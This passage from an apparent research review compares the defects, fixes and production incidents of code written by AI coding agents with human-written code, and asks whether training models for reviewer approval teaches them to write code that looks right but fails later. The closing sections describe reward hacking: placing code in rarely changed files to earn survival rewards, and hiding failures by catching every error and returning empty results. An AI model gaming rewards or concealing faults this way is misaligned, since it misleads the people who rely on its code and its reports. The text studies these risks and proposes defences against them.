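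On balance, the evidence suggests that agents' code is fixed somewhat more often. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted verified fixes to PRs, while Xia and Miller counted corrected lines in a separate collection of projects. Both compared code within repositories. The absolute difference is modest, at about 1.3 more fixed PRs per 100 within 30 days and 1.3 more corrected lines per 100 within 180 days.

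### Who wrote the code and who repaired it

All these comparisons rely on labels such as a branch name, a robot account or a line crediting an AI co-author. Rahman and colleagues examined 325 merged PRs labelled as agents' work and found that the agent had made every substantive change in 67.1%, an agent and a person had both contributed in 21.8%, and a person had done all the substantive work in 6.2%. An estimated 5.5% of PRs labelled as human showed signs of AI that the dataset had missed. Programmers can also paste in a model's code without leaving a trace.

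These errors hardly changed the survival results. Removing the PRs that were actually human work moved the earlier study's main estimate from 0.83 to 0.84. Attribution matters much more for determining who repairs agents' code. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the same agent opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' PRs. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code, or 83.7% if commits crediting an AI co-author count as an agent's.

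Fixes are only one kind of change, which explains part of this conflict. Another part probably comes from Codex, whose commits appear under the programmer's own account. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues identified the author of a fix from the dataset's label for the whole PR, so they could recognise Codex's work. But Rahman and colleagues identified the author of each later commit from its account name, which would usually lead them to count Codex's commits as human.

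### Static-analysis warnings

Static-analysis tools search code for known kinds of fault without running it, so they can find faults nobody has noticed. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran one of these tools, SonarQube, on the code before and after 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests by agents in Python projects. The fixes introduced 1,190 issues, but these came from only 190 of the pull requests (16%), and one by Cursor introduced 233.

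Of the issues, 89% were "code smells", such as repeated text or overly complicated functions, which make code harder to maintain. Another 7% were security-sensitive passages that someone should check. Only 48, or 4%, were classed as bugs, and nearly half of those were calls to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a Python program when it reaches that line. Cynthia and colleagues had no human-written fixes for comparison, so readers can't tell from the 16% whether agents do worse than people.

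Two of the other studies compare agents with people on security warnings, and they disagree. Kraishan found at least one suspicious pattern in 2.9% of agents' PRs and 4.6% of people's, though the rates per line were similar. Xia and Miller found 1.14 times as many warnings per changed line in agents' code as in people's, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. The studies used different tools, projects and periods, so the disagreement may have several causes.

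None of these tools is likely to flag the invoice cache, because its arguments are correct and it contains no suspicious call. To flag it, a tool would need information that invoices belong to customers.

### Outages and debugging time

Surveys cover production directly, but they record what managers and engineers believe, and companies that sell remedies commissioned most of the recent ones. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies, which the research firm Coleman Parkes carried out for the debugging company Undo. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of these leaders said their organisation had had an incident or outage in the past six months linked to its use of AI coding tools. The leaders estimated that their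 engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Without the same estimates from before the tools arrived, nobody can tell how much of that debugging is due to AI.

Other companies report similar opinions. Qodo, which sells code review tools, reports in *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026) that one in four of the 500 American engineers and engineering leaders surveyed said AI-generated code had directly caused a complete outage. Lightrun, which sells tools for debugging live software, puts the share of AI-generated code that needs manual debugging in production at 43% in *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), based on the views of 200 operations leaders.

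A high percentage of companies can be affected even when the risk per change is low. Suppose a company merges 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and each has a 0.2% chance of causing an incident. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. A survey of such companies would produce a figure close to Undo's or Qodo's, and a similar survey about human-written code might produce one just as high.

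*The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) presents survey results from New Relic, which sells software for monitoring production systems. Most respondents rated AI-generated code above human code at review, yet 78% reported more incidents after it shipped. We would expect these answers if models had learned to write code that reviewers like but that fails later. But 62% also said their teams ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line, so weaker review could produce the same answers, as could a larger volume of code.

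### Measured incident rates

Incident records are better evidence than opinions. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports that production incidents per PR rose by 242.7% as teams adopted AI. The report uses two years of data from 22,000 developers, collected by the company's engineering analytics platform.

PRs also became 51% larger, so each had more code that could fail. If that figure applies to the average PR, incidents per changed line rose about 2.3-fold. Faros also reports 28% more bugs per PR, but on the same assumption, bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. The same data can therefore be read as a sharp decline in quality or a slight improvement, depending on the fault counted and the unit.

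Cortex's *AI is making engineering faster but not better* reports a much smaller rise in incidents per PR, 23.5%, and an increase in the change failure rate. DX's *Change failure rate* defines this rate as the percentage of production deployments that disrupt the service or need a remedy. Cortex also sells software to engineering teams.

Both companies compare whole organisations over time. They don't separate incidents caused by AI-written changes from those caused by human-written ones, and a company that adopts AI may also release more often, lose experienced staff or start recording incidents more carefully. A detailed incident report could avoid this problem by tracing an outage to a particular change and documenting who or what wrote it, which tests it had passed and what the reviewer had seen. A large collection of such reports, including those on human-written changes, would show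 which latent defects get past each check.

### What the records can't show about training

The field studies show that agents' merged code can contain latent defects, but not that training for approval caused them. The researchers know which product opened a pull request, though sometimes not with certainty. They don't know which version of a model wrote the code, what mix of tests and judgements supplied the model's training reward, or how that mix changed between versions.

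Differences between agents, such as Codex's and Devin's revert rates, can't isolate the effect of training, because the agents differed in far more than their training. Latent defects aren't a sign of any particular training either, since merged PRs written by people, whom no optimiser had trained to win approval, also needed fixes.

An AI company could learn much more from data it already has or could easily collect. For each merged change, it would need the model version, the reward used to train it, the task, the amount of review and any later fix or incident. It could then repeat the proposed comparison of approval-trained and test-trained models on live work by randomly assigning incoming tasks to the two models. Distinguishing a follow-up fix rate of 2.34% from one of 3.68% would take roughly 2,500 merged changes from each model, and more if the changes came from only a few projects.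 The company should also compare the faults that reviewers caught before merging. If the approval-trained model had fewer of those but more faults in production, it would have learned mainly to avoid the mistakes that reviewers see.

### Production outcomes as a training signal

A trainer could also base the reward on later fixes and incidents, so that a model isn't rewarded for code that looks right but later fails.

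The simplest reward based on what happens after merging would favor code that stays unchanged, much as Cursor already measures whether its agent's edits remain in the codebase. But *Will It Survive?* suggests that such a reward would depend heavily on where the code is. A file's size and recent history predicted whether an agent's code in it would be modified (AUC 0.78) better than the code itself did (AUC 0.70). A model rewarded for survival could therefore gain by putting its code in files that rarely change. A trainer would have to compare each change with what usually happens to similar files, and count only verified faults.

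A different weakness of rewarding the absence of incidents is that it also rewards faulty changes whose faults are never traced to them. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 merged changes are faulty, and that monitoring traces 10 of the faults to the changes responsible. The other 30 faulty changes earn full reward, a false positive rate of 75%. These errors wouldn't be random, because the missed faults would mostly be silent, slow to appear or hard to trace. The model might even learn to hide failures, for example by writing a search function that catches every error and returns an empty list, which sets off fewer alarms than a crash.

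Production results also fit poorly with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. A project merges only one attempt, so the rejected ones have no production results to compare with.

Turning each incident into a test would solve this problem and remove much of the delay. If customer 42 reports seeing another customer's invoices, an engineer can write a hidden test with two customers. That test can then be used to score every later attempt at the same task, and at similar ones, within minutes. For faults that depend on load, the trainer could replay recorded traffic against all the attempts in a copy of the service. These tests would still cover only faults that somebody had noticed, so the trainer should keep some kinds of incident out of the reward and use them only to check whether the model's code has become safer or its faults have become harder to notice.
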